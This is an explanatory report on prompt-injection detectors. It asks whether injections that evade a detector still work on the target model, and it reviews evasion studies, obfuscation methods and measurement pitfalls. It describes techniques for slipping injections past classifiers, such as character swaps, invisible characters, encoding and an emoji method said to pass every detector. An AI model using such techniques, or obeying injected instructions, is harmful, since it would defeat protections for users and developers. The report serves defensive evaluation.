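# Do Prompt Injections That Evade Detectors Still Work on the Target Model?

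## What a detector judges and what the target model does

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its assigned task. This is possible because an application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material it concerns (an email, a web page, the output of a software tool) into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Nothing in that sequence enforces the difference between instructions and material to be read. Suppose a user uploads a report on crop yields and asks for a summary, and the report contains an instruction for any AI system to end its summary with the word "marigold". If the summary ends with "marigold", the injection has worked. The payload, the instruction that the attacker wants the model to carry out, is harmless here, but in other attacks it is to forward a file or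 send money.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, describes the model's input as a system prompt, a user message and a set of data segments. An injection is direct when the attacker's text is in the user message and indirect when it is in the data, as in the crop report. Because the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, the survey defines success as the probability that the reply meets the attacker's objective, without reference to a detector.

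Jailbreaking is a different attack, which targets the model's safety training to get content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and its payload may be something that no safety training would make a model refuse, like "marigold". Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the name "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. The two attacks overlap, and detectors often don't distinguish them. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a widely used open detector, defines both attacks but gives them a single label, "malicious". The detector's first version had separate labels, but *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's developers thought the "jailbreak" label fitted the usual definition of injection better.

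### From input to action

A detector is a classifier that protects a language model, called the target model, by scoring input before the model acts on it. For the crop report, the application first extracts the text and puts it into the format it uses for documents. This step can alter an attack. For example, AgentDojo, a simulated office, banking, travel and chat environment for testing agents, re-wraps long passages when it formats tool outputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that a simple text search could not find injected passages for this reason.

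The detector then splits the text into tokens and computes a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the application blocks the text. An agent (a model that can call tools) may instead drop the document or stop and ask a human. If the score is below the threshold, the text goes unchanged to the target model, which processes it together with the system prompt and the user's request and produces a reply or a tool call. The application then shows the reply or executes the call. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the detector keeps no memory between inputs and does not receive the target model's output, so its verdict cannot depend on what the model does next.

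A detector's evasion rate, the share of attacks it passes as benign, depends heavily on its threshold. Liu ran PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, on AgentDojo tool outputs. At its default threshold, it caught nearly three-quarters of the injected outputs but also flagged a fifth of the harmless ones, including a message confirming a password change, which scored 1.00. At a threshold high enough that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. The evasion rate rose from about a quarter to about 98%, although the attacks were the same and no target model had read any of them.

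Meta writes in its model card that Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether "the attack is likely to succeed". This is a reasonable criterion for a filter that has to work in front of many different models. But it means the detector can correctly label an attack "malicious" even if the attack would have had no effect on the target model.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares how well five methods detect attacks that work and attacks that fail. The methods look for injections in the target model's internal activity, rather than in the text alone. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and recorded which replies materially followed the attacker's instruction before matching those outcomes to the scores. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack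 scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PIShield reached 0.898 for attacks that failed and 0.637 for attacks that worked. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, showed the reverse pattern, with 0.691 for failures and 0.949 for successes.

For each of the five methods, the results went in the same direction on both models. These were adapted versions of the methods, and Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened ones that worked, so the proportion of successes in their collection is poor evidence of how often ordinary attacks succeed. Still, a detector that is good at detecting failed attacks can be much worse at detecting successful ones.

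### Why the detector and the model read the same text differently

Network security had a version of this problem in the 1990s. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examined intrusion detection systems, which search copies of network traffic for signs of attack. The monitor and the receiving computer must both reassemble messages from packets, and they do not always do it the same way. An attacker can therefore add junk to the monitor's copy using packets that the receiver rejects, which the paper calls insertion, or hide part of a message in packets that only the receiver accepts, which it calls evasion. Operating systems also differed in which data they kept when two fragments overlapped, so a monitor could not determine what the receiver had read without information about the receiver's operating system. All four products tested were vulnerable.

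The comparison fails because the receivers differ. The receiver in 1998 followed fixed rules, so an attacker who understood them correctly could count on the original request arriving intact. A language model receives the altered text itself and has to work out what it means, which it may get wrong.

Training accounts for much of the difference between detector and model. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most stand-alone detectors are small language models from the BERT family, fine-tuned to classify text using harmless prompts and known attacks. Liu found that such detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. PIGuard's training data include 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the product names of a simulated shop, where the surrounding text was unfamiliar,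 having trained on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with attacks that were not in the data.

The gap is wider when the detector is much smaller than the target model. The detectors in Liu's comparison have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while Gupta and Tembey's Qwen model has about 35 billion. A larger model with broader training may well be able to interpret a language or an encoding that a small classifier cannot. Not every detector is smaller than its target, though. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a general language model with a suitable prompt as the detector, which can be the same model that performs the user's task.

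The detector and the target model can also split the same text into different tokens. Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to resist tricks such as inserted spaces and broken-up words. A change that one model's tokenizer corrects for may still reach the other model as odd fragments.

A detector and its target model can also differ in how much text they take in at once. Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs and scan the pieces in parallel. Some other detectors cut off the end of long inputs. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these limits with the 400,000 tokens that GPT-5.1 accepts, and shows that an instruction spread over a long text can look harmless in every piece the detector reads. It also notes that if the attacker breaks the instruction up too much, the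 target model can no longer put it together.

The detector also usually lacks context. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the input is a bare string, with no system prompt or user request. "End the summary with marigold" is an ordinary request when the user types it and an attack when it appears in the crop report, but the detector receives the same string in both cases. Liu's results from supplying the missing context were mixed. Two general models that saw the user's request caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate, less than the best dedicated detectors. Giving the request to a small detector called Sheltron raised its false alarms on one benchmark from 4.4% to 69.7% of harmless outputs, possibly because nobody had trained it to use that information.

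Finally, the target model may have tools. An agent can open a file or run a program, which gives it new text that the detector scores only if the developer also screens tool outputs. Tools also determine what an attack can achieve. An injected instruction to send an email fails in a summariser that cannot send email.

### Types of obfuscation

Obfuscation changes a payload's form in the hope of keeping its meaning while hiding it from a detector. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, catalogues the techniques, and the general types are these:

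- Character changes misspell words or swap letters for similar-looking symbols.
- Invisible characters sit in the text without showing on a screen.
- Encoding rewrites the instruction in another system of symbols, such as the Base64 scheme that email software uses for attachments.
- Translation moves some or all of the instruction into another language.
- Rewording keeps the request but changes the vocabulary, sentence structure or style.
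- Splitting distributes the instruction over several parts of a text or several turns of a conversation.

Hiding text from people is different from hiding it from a detector. A human reader can't see white letters on a white page, but a program that extracts the text gets the same characters it would get if the letters were black, and so do the detector and the model.

McHugh also separates the attacker's intent, the wording that conveys it, and the effect, which is what the product does once the model has interpreted the wording. Obfuscation changes the wording, and the attacker hopes the effect will stay the same. It may not, because the model may misinterpret the instruction, or interpret it correctly but treat it as material to summarise. Shire and Kim make the same point about their own benchmark, where "attack success" means only that the detector let the text through. From here on,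 attack success rate means the share of attacks after which the target model carries out the payload's instructions.

### Four outcomes and the chain behind them

A detector can catch or miss an attack, and the attack can work on the target model or fail. A caught attack counts as working if it succeeds when run with the detector switched off. The table sorts 100 hypothetical attacks into these four outcomes, first in plain form and then after obfuscation.

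| Outcome | What it means | Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Caught, would have worked | The detector prevented a real attack | 72 | 4 |
| Caught, would have failed | The verdict was correct, but the block changed nothing for this model | 18 | 36 |
| Missed, works | The attacker gets the intended result | 8 | 6 |
| Missed, fails | The text evaded the detector and had no effect | 2 | 54 |

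Obfuscation raises the evasion rate in this example from 10% to 60%, but the end-to-end success rate, the share of all attacks that both pass the detector and work, falls from 8% to 6%. A test of the detector alone would show only the rise in evasion, which would look like a collapse of the defense. With the detector off, obfuscating the same payloads cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 10%. This drop of 70 percentage points is the payload degradation. Had the degradation been milder, so that half of the 60 missed attacks still worked, the end-to-end rate would have risen to 30%.

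Injections often fail even when the attacker makes no explicit attempt to obfuscate them. Damianakis and Psounis gathered the distinct entries from two public injection contests and found that only about 2% had achieved their objective. That figure does not separate attacks that a defence stopped from attacks that the model ignored, so it cannot be used to estimate payload degradation.

To see where an attack fails, it helps to break success into steps. The detector has to pass the text. The target model has to recover the instruction, which means reconstructing it correctly from its obfuscated form. It has to obey the instruction rather than treat it as data. And it has to carry the instruction out. The end-to-end success rate is then a product of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

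P(success) = P(pass) × P(recover | pass) × P(obey | pass, recover) × P(carry out | pass, recover, obey)

The first factor, the evasion rate, depends on the detector and its threshold. The second depends on how well the target model handles the altered text, and should be close to 1 for a plain payload. The third depends on whether the model gives instructions in a document any authority, which depends partly on its training and partly on the system prompt. The fourth covers everything after that, as the model may lack the right tool, make a mistake halfway through, or be blocked by a permission check. In the invented example, factors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 multiply to give the 6% in the table.

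The equation assumes that no attack succeeds while skipping a step. This is nearly always a safe assumption, though a model could in principle produce the attacker's word by accident or act on an instruction it only partly understood. The factors can also change separately. Replacing the target model with one that reads encodings better raises the second factor but doesn't change the first, so a measurement of end-to-end success applies only to the detector and model tested together.

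The conditions in the formula matter too, because a detector may catch working and failing attacks at different rates. The invented detector in the table catches both at the same rate, so multiplying its evasion rate by the attack success rate with the detector off gives the correct end-to-end success rate (60% of 10% is 6%). Gupta and Tembey's results suggest that real detection methods catch them at different rates, which would make the same calculation wrong for a published evasion rate. If a method scores successful attacks highest, as Attention Tracker did, most of the attacks it misses will tend to be ones that fail on the target model, and the calculation will overstate end-to-end success. It will understate end-to-end success for a method like PIShield, which will tend to miss a disproportionate share of working attacks.

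## Tests that measure only detector evasion

The simplest way to test a detector is to take attacks it should recognise, alter them, and count how many it then passes as benign. This measures only P(pass), the first factor in the chain. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on six detectors: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's original Prompt Guard, two versions of a detector from the security company Protect AI, one from Vijil, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect.

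The researchers used twenty methods to alter 476 prompt injections from a public dataset and 78 jailbreaks from an open repository. Twelve methods change characters, for example by replacing letters with numbers, adding accents, or hiding the text in characters that don't show on a screen. The other eight change selected words, mostly by replacing them with synonyms or misspelling them.

The word-level methods estimate which words in an injection contribute most to the detector's classification, change those first, and stop when the detector labels the text "benign". Some also check that the new wording resembles the old. But the search doesn't test the injection on the target model, so a version that evades the detector counts as a success even if the changes ruined the attack.

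### Evasion before and after obfuscation

The table gives the share of prompt injections that each detector classified as benign, averaged over the methods of each kind. NeMo Guard is missing because Hackett and colleagues tested it only on jailbreaks. After character changes, NeMo Guard classified 72.54% of the jailbreaks as benign.

| Detector | Unaltered | Character changes | Word changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
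| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.92% | 87.95% | 14.76% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 95.18% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% | 71.98% | 62.91% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% | 70.44% | 2.76% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | 67.87% |

Azure Prompt Shield missed 71.98% of the injections after character changes, but it had already missed about 41% in their original form, so the changes added about 31 percentage points. For Protect AI v1, they added only about 16 points, because the detector already missed most of the original injections. Meta's Prompt Guard and Vijil's detector caught almost all of the original injections, so nearly all of their misses after the character changes were due to those changes.

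These differences are approximate, because the baselines probably include jailbreaks as well as injections. The dataset's test portion contains 650 attacks, and Hackett and colleagues removed the jailbreaks to get their 476 injections. Azure's baseline detection rate of 58.92% equals 383 out of 650, but no whole number out of 476 gives that percentage. The same is true of the other four detectors.

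One character method, which hides text behind an emoji, got every injection past every detector. If the published average gives the twelve methods equal weight, the other eleven got only about 13% of injections past Protect AI v2, less than the 16% it missed in plain form. Some character changes may have made the attacks easier to catch, plausibly because a request full of odd symbols looks unlike ordinary text. The difference in collections could also explain a gap this small.

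Azure missed eight of the 78 jailbreaks before anyone altered them. Word-level changes got an average of 12.98% past it, or about ten of the 78, so the baseline misses account for most of that result.

Hackett and colleagues also tested whether one detector can help an attacker evade another. Azure returns only a verdict, which gives an attacker little guidance on which words to change, but anyone can download Protect AI v2 and read its scores. The researchers used those scores to choose which words to change, then submitted the altered text to Azure. For prompt injections, seven of the eight word-level methods evaded Azure more often this way, by up to ten percentage points.

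The gains on jailbreaks are smaller than the percentages suggest. The largest relative gain, 33%, was a rise from nine evading jailbreaks to twelve. The injection results are still useful because they suggest that detectors from different developers rely on some of the same words, which can be tested without a target model.

### Did the altered prompts still work?

Hackett and colleagues call all these figures "attack success rates", but they count an altered attack as successful if it is "misclassified as benign", so in this report's terms the figures are evasion rates. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the target model behind the detectors, but the paper does not report how often the attacks worked on it.

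The paper's abstract nonetheless claims that the methods evade detection "while maintaining adversarial utility", meaning that the attacks still work. Mindgard, the company behind the research, likewise claims in its summary *Bypassing LLM guardrails* (2025) that character changes keep prompts "understandable to the underlying LLM". Hackett and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's limitations section, where they concede under the heading "Adversarial Prompt Efficacy" that the changes may affect how well the original prompts work. They write that they did evaluate whether altered prompts still functioned, but that more rigorous quantitative analysis is needed to determine the effect on success rates.

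The claim and the concession are compatible if they concern different things. Seeing some altered prompts work on a model would show that an attack can survive obfuscation, but not how often. Without a count, the claim can't support an estimate of how much obfuscation degrades the payload. "Understandable" is also a weaker property than "effective", since a model may understand an instruction without obeying it.

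The examples that Hackett and colleagues published suggest that the original request survives some changes much better than others. One word-level method removed a letter from "fake" in a request for a fake news article, a typo most readers would easily correct. Another changed a request for "sensitive information" about a patient into one for "specific information". This counts as a success because the detector passed it, but the attacker wanted something confidential, and a model could satisfy the new request with a harmless detail. In a third example, a "demand" for access to confidential data became a statement that the speaker would "postulate" access, which is barely a request.

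The word swaps also make the detector's verdict hard to interpret. A detector might reasonably treat the word "sensitive" as a sign of an attack. If removing it makes the text less harmful, the detector's lower score is partly correct because the text's request has changed, but the test records the lower score as a blind spot. To separate the two, someone has to judge whether both versions still make the same request.

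One of the published jailbreaks could not have succeeded on any model as printed, because it contains no harmful question for the model to answer. It is a template that instructs the model to adopt an unrestricted persona and ends with a placeholder for the attacker's question. The character method garbled the whole template, including the placeholder. A detector can still be right to flag such a template, but testing whether the template evades detection doesn't measure how often the target model would comply.

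Several of the injections have a similar problem. They ask for confidential company finances or patient records, which a model can disclose only if the application has given it access.

The highest evasion rates need the most careful interpretation. An instruction hidden in invisible characters may evade a detector because its tokenizer discards the characters or because they mean nothing to the classifier. The target model may be unable to read the instruction for the same reasons. Differences in training may still let the target model understand some altered text that the detector misses, as Hackett and colleagues argue, but the evasion rate could be 100% even if the model understood none of it.

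### Two meanings of "attack success rate"

Other studies report evasion as "attack success". The evasion rate can differ greatly from the rate at which the same attacks work on the target model, and it is often unclear from a results table which rate it contains.

Throughout *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) uses "success" to mean that a prompt reaches the model unfiltered. Wang wrote 250 attack prompts, 25 in each of ten categories, aimed at a simulated assistant that should only answer questions about email. Wang tested the prompts with no defence, then with a keyword filter, then with a filter that also looked for structural oddities such as encoded text, and finally with one that also analysed the writer's intent.

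With no defence, all ten categories therefore have a success rate of 1.00 by definition, and so would any harmless text. When a study runs attacks on a real model, the undefended condition is one of the most informative, since it shows how often the model follows the payload when nothing blocks it, and payload degradation would also appear there. The undefended condition in *AttackEval* provides no information about either.

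Obfuscated prompts did best against the filters, with rates of 0.84, 0.72 and 0.76 as the defences grew stronger. Wang attributes their resilience to the model's ability to decode obfuscated text that the defence can't. However, the limitations section describes the victim as "a rule-based simulation rather than a live production LLM". The experiment could therefore show that the filters failed to decode the text, but Wang had to assume that a model would have decoded it.

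The rise from 0.72 to 0.76, or one more prompt out of 25, is also odd. Wang describes the strongest filter as the previous one plus an extra check. An extra check cannot let more prompts through, so either the strongest filter did not keep all the earlier checks or one of the figures is wrong.

*AttackEval*'s most striking number, a 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation, comes from a formula. If P_A and P_B are the rates at which the two kinds of attack pass the filter separately, Wang estimates the combined rate as

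P_A + P_B − P_A × P_B + ε

where ε is a bonus of between 0.04 and 0.14 for how well the two techniques complement each other. With 0.76 for obfuscation and 0.44 for emotional manipulation, the formula gives 0.866 before the bonus. Wang's result implies a bonus of about 0.11.

Without the bonus, this is the probability that at least one of two independent attempts gets through. But a combined prompt is a single attempt, and a filter that blocks on any warning sign would have to miss both techniques. If the misses were independent, the probability would be 0.76 × 0.44, or about 33%. The real figure could be higher, since obfuscation might also hide the emotional language. Measuring it would require running the combined prompts through the filter, and the result would still only be an evasion rate, which doesn't show whether the prompts work on the target model.

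The ambiguity is more serious in the paper's claims about the models themselves. *AttackEval* concludes that the most capable models remain vulnerable to obfuscation at a rate of 0.76, while direct commands to ignore instructions succeed at 0.24 and attempts to assign the model a new persona at 0.12. These are exactly the rates at which the three kinds of prompt passed the strongest filter. A reader who takes "attack success" to mean that the model obeyed would conclude that a leading model obeys about three-quarters of obfuscated injections, but the simulation provides no evidence for this.

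### Why test a detector alone?

Shire and Kim deliberately leave the target model out of their benchmark. They argue that end-to-end success mixes the detector's behaviour with the model's tendency to comply, and doesn't account for the harm of blocking legitimate requests.

An end-to-end success rate depends on the target model as well as the detector. Suppose a model obeys only 2% of the injections it receives. Even with a detector that blocks nothing, the attack success rate would be 2%, which would make the detector look excellent. If the developer later switched to a more obedient model, the rate would rise and the detector would seem to be at fault, though it hadn't changed. Measuring the detector separately avoids this problem and lets developers compare versions without repeating every test on every model.

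Results on harmless prompts matter because a detector can reach zero evasion by flagging everything. Shire and Kim measured false alarms on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, prompt design and related subjects, chosen or written to provoke them. They also collected 405 attacks with character-level obfuscation. The table shows four ready-made detectors at their default settings, with shares rounded to the nearest percent.

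| Detector | Ordinary attacks missed | Obfuscated attacks missed | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-PI | 6% | 3% | 80% |
| Protect AI v2 | 14% | 9% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 58% | 52% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 63% | 68% | 15% |

Judged on evasion alone, DeBERTa-PI is clearly the best of these detectors, but it also flagged four-fifths of the harmless security prompts. When Shire and Kim put harmless prompts into unusual formats, such as the structured data that software tools return, it flagged every one. In this group, the fewer obfuscated attacks a detector missed, the more false alarms it raised. Part of this pattern is due to where the thresholds are set. When Shire and Kim lowered Protect AI v2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, its misses on obfuscated attacks fell from 9% to about 4%, while its false alarms rose from 22% to 32%. Llama Guard is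 also a general safety classifier that wasn't designed specifically to detect injections.

Three of the four detectors missed a smaller share of obfuscated attacks than of ordinary ones. The two sets contain different payloads, so this doesn't show that obfuscation made attacks easier to detect. A miss rate on obfuscated text needs a baseline from the same payloads in plain form. Prompt Guard 2 missed 68% of the obfuscated attacks, which would look like evidence that obfuscation worked if the detector had not also missed 63% of the ordinary ones.

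Protect AI v2 appears in both studies. It missed about 20% of the injections that Hackett and colleagues altered with character changes, and 9% of Shire and Kim's obfuscated attacks. Shire and Kim's attacks use only three kinds of alteration (numbers for letters, look-alike symbols and invisible characters), while Hackett and colleagues' include the emoji method that defeated every detector. An evasion rate depends on the attacks as well as the detector, so neither number is the detector's "true" rate.

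Testing detectors alone also let Shire and Kim find out why false alarms persist. A detector they trained on their own data was almost perfect on held-out examples of the same kind, but it flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. About a third of the full harmless set scored 0.9 or higher, so the detector would still have flagged those prompts if the threshold had been slightly higher.

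Adding 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data cut the false alarm rate from 48% to 0.1% on prompts that Shire and Kim had written themselves, but barely changed the rate on the public prompts. An experiment that recorded only successful attacks on a target model would have missed this problem.

False alarms also matter more as attacks become rarer. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in a thousand were an attack, only 7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. They use its false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless text, which is much lower than its false-alarm rate on the security prompts.

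However, an experimenter can record the detector's verdict on every input, including harmless ones, and also run the attacks on a target model. Shire and Kim's argument gives good reason to report the detector's errors separately, but less reason to test only the detector.

### Evasion as a ceiling

The evasion rate, P(pass), is an upper limit on the end-to-end success rate, because the later probabilities it is multiplied by are at most 1. If a detector passes 60 of 100 attacks, at most 60 can succeed, however readily the model follows injected instructions.

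This makes a low evasion rate more informative than a high one. Meta's Prompt Guard missed an average of 2.76% of injections after word-level changes, or about 13 of the 476. Even a target model that obeyed every instruction it received could not have followed more than those 13, so a developer worried only about these inputs would not need to test the model. Vijil's detector missed 87.95% after character changes, so the attack success rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 88%.

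The ceiling holds only for the inputs tested, with the same detector at the same threshold. An average can also understate the ceiling for an attacker who chooses the most evasive method. Azure's 71.98% is an average over twelve character methods, but an attacker who knew about the emoji method would use it every time. The ceiling for that method is 100%, so the test doesn't rule out any success rate. Attackers who keep revising their text in response to the detector may find weaknesses that a fixed collection misses, and Shire and Kim explicitly exclude such attackers from their benchmark.

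The ceiling also doesn't measure payload degradation. Hackett and colleagues already had matched pairs of prompts and GPT-4o-mini, which is most of what they needed to measure it. Finding out how far the end-to-end rate falls below the ceiling requires running the missed attacks on the target model and counting how many work.

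## Experiments that run missed attacks on a target model

In June 2026, a researcher published an experiment that tested attacks on three open detectors: Protect AI v2 and the 86M and 22M versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The researcher also ran the same attacks, including those the detectors missed, on two target models to see which ones worked.

The researcher set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of prompts written directly to a model, and used that threshold in every later test. The attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions embedded in material such as emails, web pages and tables. Many of BIPIA's instructions are innocuous requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, and a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. An early version of the experiment counted them as missed attacks, but the researcher later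 removed them and kept 210 injections, 30 in each of seven categories. Injections in two categories insert scams or misinformation into the reply, and those in the other five change its form, for example by making the model answer in another language.

Protect AI v2 missed 143 of the 210 injections, Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 117, and the 22M version missed 199. The researcher then ran all 210 without a detector on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A reply can sometimes meet the test for success without an attack, for example when a model uses an emoji without being told to. The researcher measured how often this happened on harmless inputs, which was close to zero, and subtracted that rate from the results for each category. The attack success rate was 0.41 on the 7B model and 0.43 on the 3B model, so more than half of the injections failed on each model.

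Liu describes the kind of BIPIA attack in the "base encoding" category as one that changes how the model answers the user, for instance by telling it to reply in Base64. The payload is in plain language, and the encoded text is what the attacker wants the model to produce. The categories named after ciphers, reversed text, emoji and translation work the same way. This part of the experiment therefore measures the effect of missed attacks but doesn't test obfuscated ones. When a cipher attack fails, the model may have understood the instruction but applied the cipher incorrectly.

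### Do detectors miss the weak attacks?

A high evasion rate would matter much less if detectors mostly missed attacks that would have failed anyway. In that case, the missed attacks would work less often than the caught ones. The table compares the two groups, and its last column gives the end-to-end success rate as a share of all 210 injections.

| Detector | Target model | Missed attacks that worked | Caught attacks that worked | Missed and worked, of all attacks |
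|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protect AI v2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 46% | 26% |
| Protect AI v2 | Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 43% | 29% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 37% | 25% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Qwen2.5-3B | 41% | 45% | 23% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 18% | 42% |

The 95% confidence intervals for missed and caught attacks overlap in every row, and the researcher concluded that there is no evidence that detectors selectively miss the weaker attacks.

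That is a fair conclusion, but overlapping intervals don't show that the rates are equal. For Protect AI v2 on the 7B model, the percentages correspond to about 55 of 143 missed attacks and 31 of 67 caught ones. The gap is eight points, and sampling error could shift it by about 14 points in either direction. Protect AI v2 might therefore miss weak attacks noticeably more often than strong ones, or it might have no such tendency. The 22M version of Prompt Guard caught only 11 attacks, so its two rows provide almost no evidence either way.

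The gap between missed and caught attacks has no consistent direction, which is better evidence. Prompt Guard 2 86M missed the same 117 attacks in both of its rows, and those attacks succeeded more often than the caught ones on one Qwen model and less often on the other.

The totals also depend heavily on one category, emoji attacks. All 30 worked on both models, and they make up more than a third of all the successes. Without them, about 27% of the attacks that Protect AI v2 missed worked on the 7B model, compared with 39% of those it caught. For Prompt Guard 2 86M, 36% of the missed attacks worked, compared with 25% of the caught ones. Either difference could be due to chance.

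The lack of a pattern makes sense given what these detectors respond to. Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 22% of the injections with harmful content but 69% of those that only change the form of the reply, so it seems to react to harmful wording. Such wording has little to do with whether a Qwen model follows an injection. In a sample of 91 of the attacks run on the 3B model, the harmful ones worked 42% of the time and the others 37%.

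A developer also can't identify the dangerous misses by looking for scores just under the threshold. The average score of a missed attack was between about 0.001 and 0.007, at most half the threshold. A rule that sent borderline cases to a human reviewer would have sent very few missed attacks.

### Detectors that read the target model's internal state

A text classifier gives an input the same score regardless of which model receives it. The five methods that Gupta and Tembey compared use more information because they measure activity inside the target model, and their results differ between successful and failed attacks.

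PIShield was better at detecting attacks that failed, and Attention Tracker was better at detecting attacks that worked. The gap was largest for J-Lens on Google's Gemma model. J-Lens looks for concepts such as "fraud" or "injection" that the model has represented internally but may not have put into words. Its AUROC was 0.788 for failed attacks and 0.519 for working ones, which is close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

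Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that some methods measure whether the model has recognised an attack, while others measure whether the attack is influencing the reply. A crude injection is easy to recognise, and a model that recognises it may be more likely to reject it. PIShield was trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones, not to detect whether the model obeys the injection. Attention Tracker measures how much the model is drawing on the untrusted text just before it answers, which is closer to what makes an attack work.

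The comparison depends on how reliably Gupta and Tembey sorted successes from failures. A language model judged each reply twice, with different instructions each time, and a further pass settled 645 doubtful cases among the 4,000 original runs. Quoting, translating or refusing the injected instruction did not count as success. Gupta and Tembey had fixed the detection methods beforehand, so the verdicts played no part in building them.

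A weakness is that the working attacks may differ from the failing ones in wording as well as effect. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 working attacks were strengthened versions with an extra sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as authoritative. That sentence could change a method's score. But it can't fully explain the results, because only 53 of the 800 working attacks on Qwen were strengthened, and all five methods showed a difference in the same direction there.

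Gupta and Tembey also cite results from BASIS, a 2026 system with separate probes for the presence of an attack and for its success. The presence probe separated attacks from clean inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Its AUROC was only 0.707 for telling working attacks from failing ones, while a probe trained on outcomes averaged 0.953.

These figures don't measure the share of missed attacks that work, because AUROC covers every possible threshold and a deployed detector uses only one. In the Qwen experiment, missed and caught attacks worked about equally often, but these figures make it unsafe to assume the same for other kinds of detector.

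### What two separate rates can establish

In the Qwen experiment, the researcher could report an end-to-end success rate because each attack had both a detector verdict and an outcome on the target model. Many studies give only totals, and the evasion rate and the attack success rate often come from different sources. These two totals limit the range of possible end-to-end rates but don't determine the exact rate.

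Let e be the evasion rate and s the attack success rate with the detector off, both for the same set of attacks. An end-to-end success has to be a missed attack and a working attack, so its rate can't be higher than e or higher than s. There is also a minimum. Suppose that a detector misses 80 of 100 attacks and that 50 of the 100 work. The two groups add up to 130, but there are only 100 attacks, so at least 30 must be in both. In general:

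max(0, e + s − 1) ≤ end-to-end success rate ≤ min(e, s)

These limits, known as the Fréchet bounds, hold however the detector's mistakes relate to the strength of the attacks. For Protect AI v2 and the 7B model, 143 missed attacks and about 86 working ones add up to 229, which is 19 more than the total of 210 attacks. Therefore, at least 19 attacks (9%) and at most 86 (41%) were both missed and working. The measured number was about 55 (26%). Multiplying e by s gives 28%. This estimate assumes that missed and caught attacks work equally often, which was roughly true here, so it is close to the measured figure.

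The gap between the limits always equals the smallest of e, 1 − e, s and 1 − s. Separate totals are therefore nearly as good as matched results when either rate is close to 0 or 1, and least useful when both rates are near one half.

Protect AI v2 is an example of the easy case. At the threshold in the table, it also flagged 40% of BIPIA's harmless documents, which few developers would accept. When the researcher raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of them, it missed 208 of the 210 injections. Liu's separate test on BIPIA had a similar result, with 0.7% of injections caught at the same false-alarm rate. If 86 of the 210 attacks work and a detector misses 208, the end-to-end rate must be between 40% and 41%, whichever two it caught.

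*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplication to estimate how often injections both pass a detector and work on the target model. The paper compares ordinary injections with fake reviews that contain no instruction to the model. The reviews invent a safety hazard so that an agent choosing a tour or a taxi rejects the honest providers and picks the attacker's listing. With no filter, the ordinary injections worked on 66.0% of queries, and a Protect AI detector passed 54% of the injections. The paper multiplies these rates to get 35.7%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 54%, depending on how many of the injections that passed the detector also work on the model.

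The fake reviews worked on 60.4% of queries and the detector flagged none of them, so their end-to-end rate is 60.4% without any assumptions. This is higher than the rate for ordinary injections anywhere within the limits, but how much higher is much less certain. The ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3, and the paper puts it at 1.7.

Even this conclusion depends on treating each attack as a single text that the detector either passes or blocks. In the experiment, the attacker wrote a quarter of the reviews on each page, and the pass rate is for individual reviews. An attack might still work after the detector removes half of its reviews, or fail after it removes just one. Testing this would require running the model on the pages with the blocked reviews taken out.

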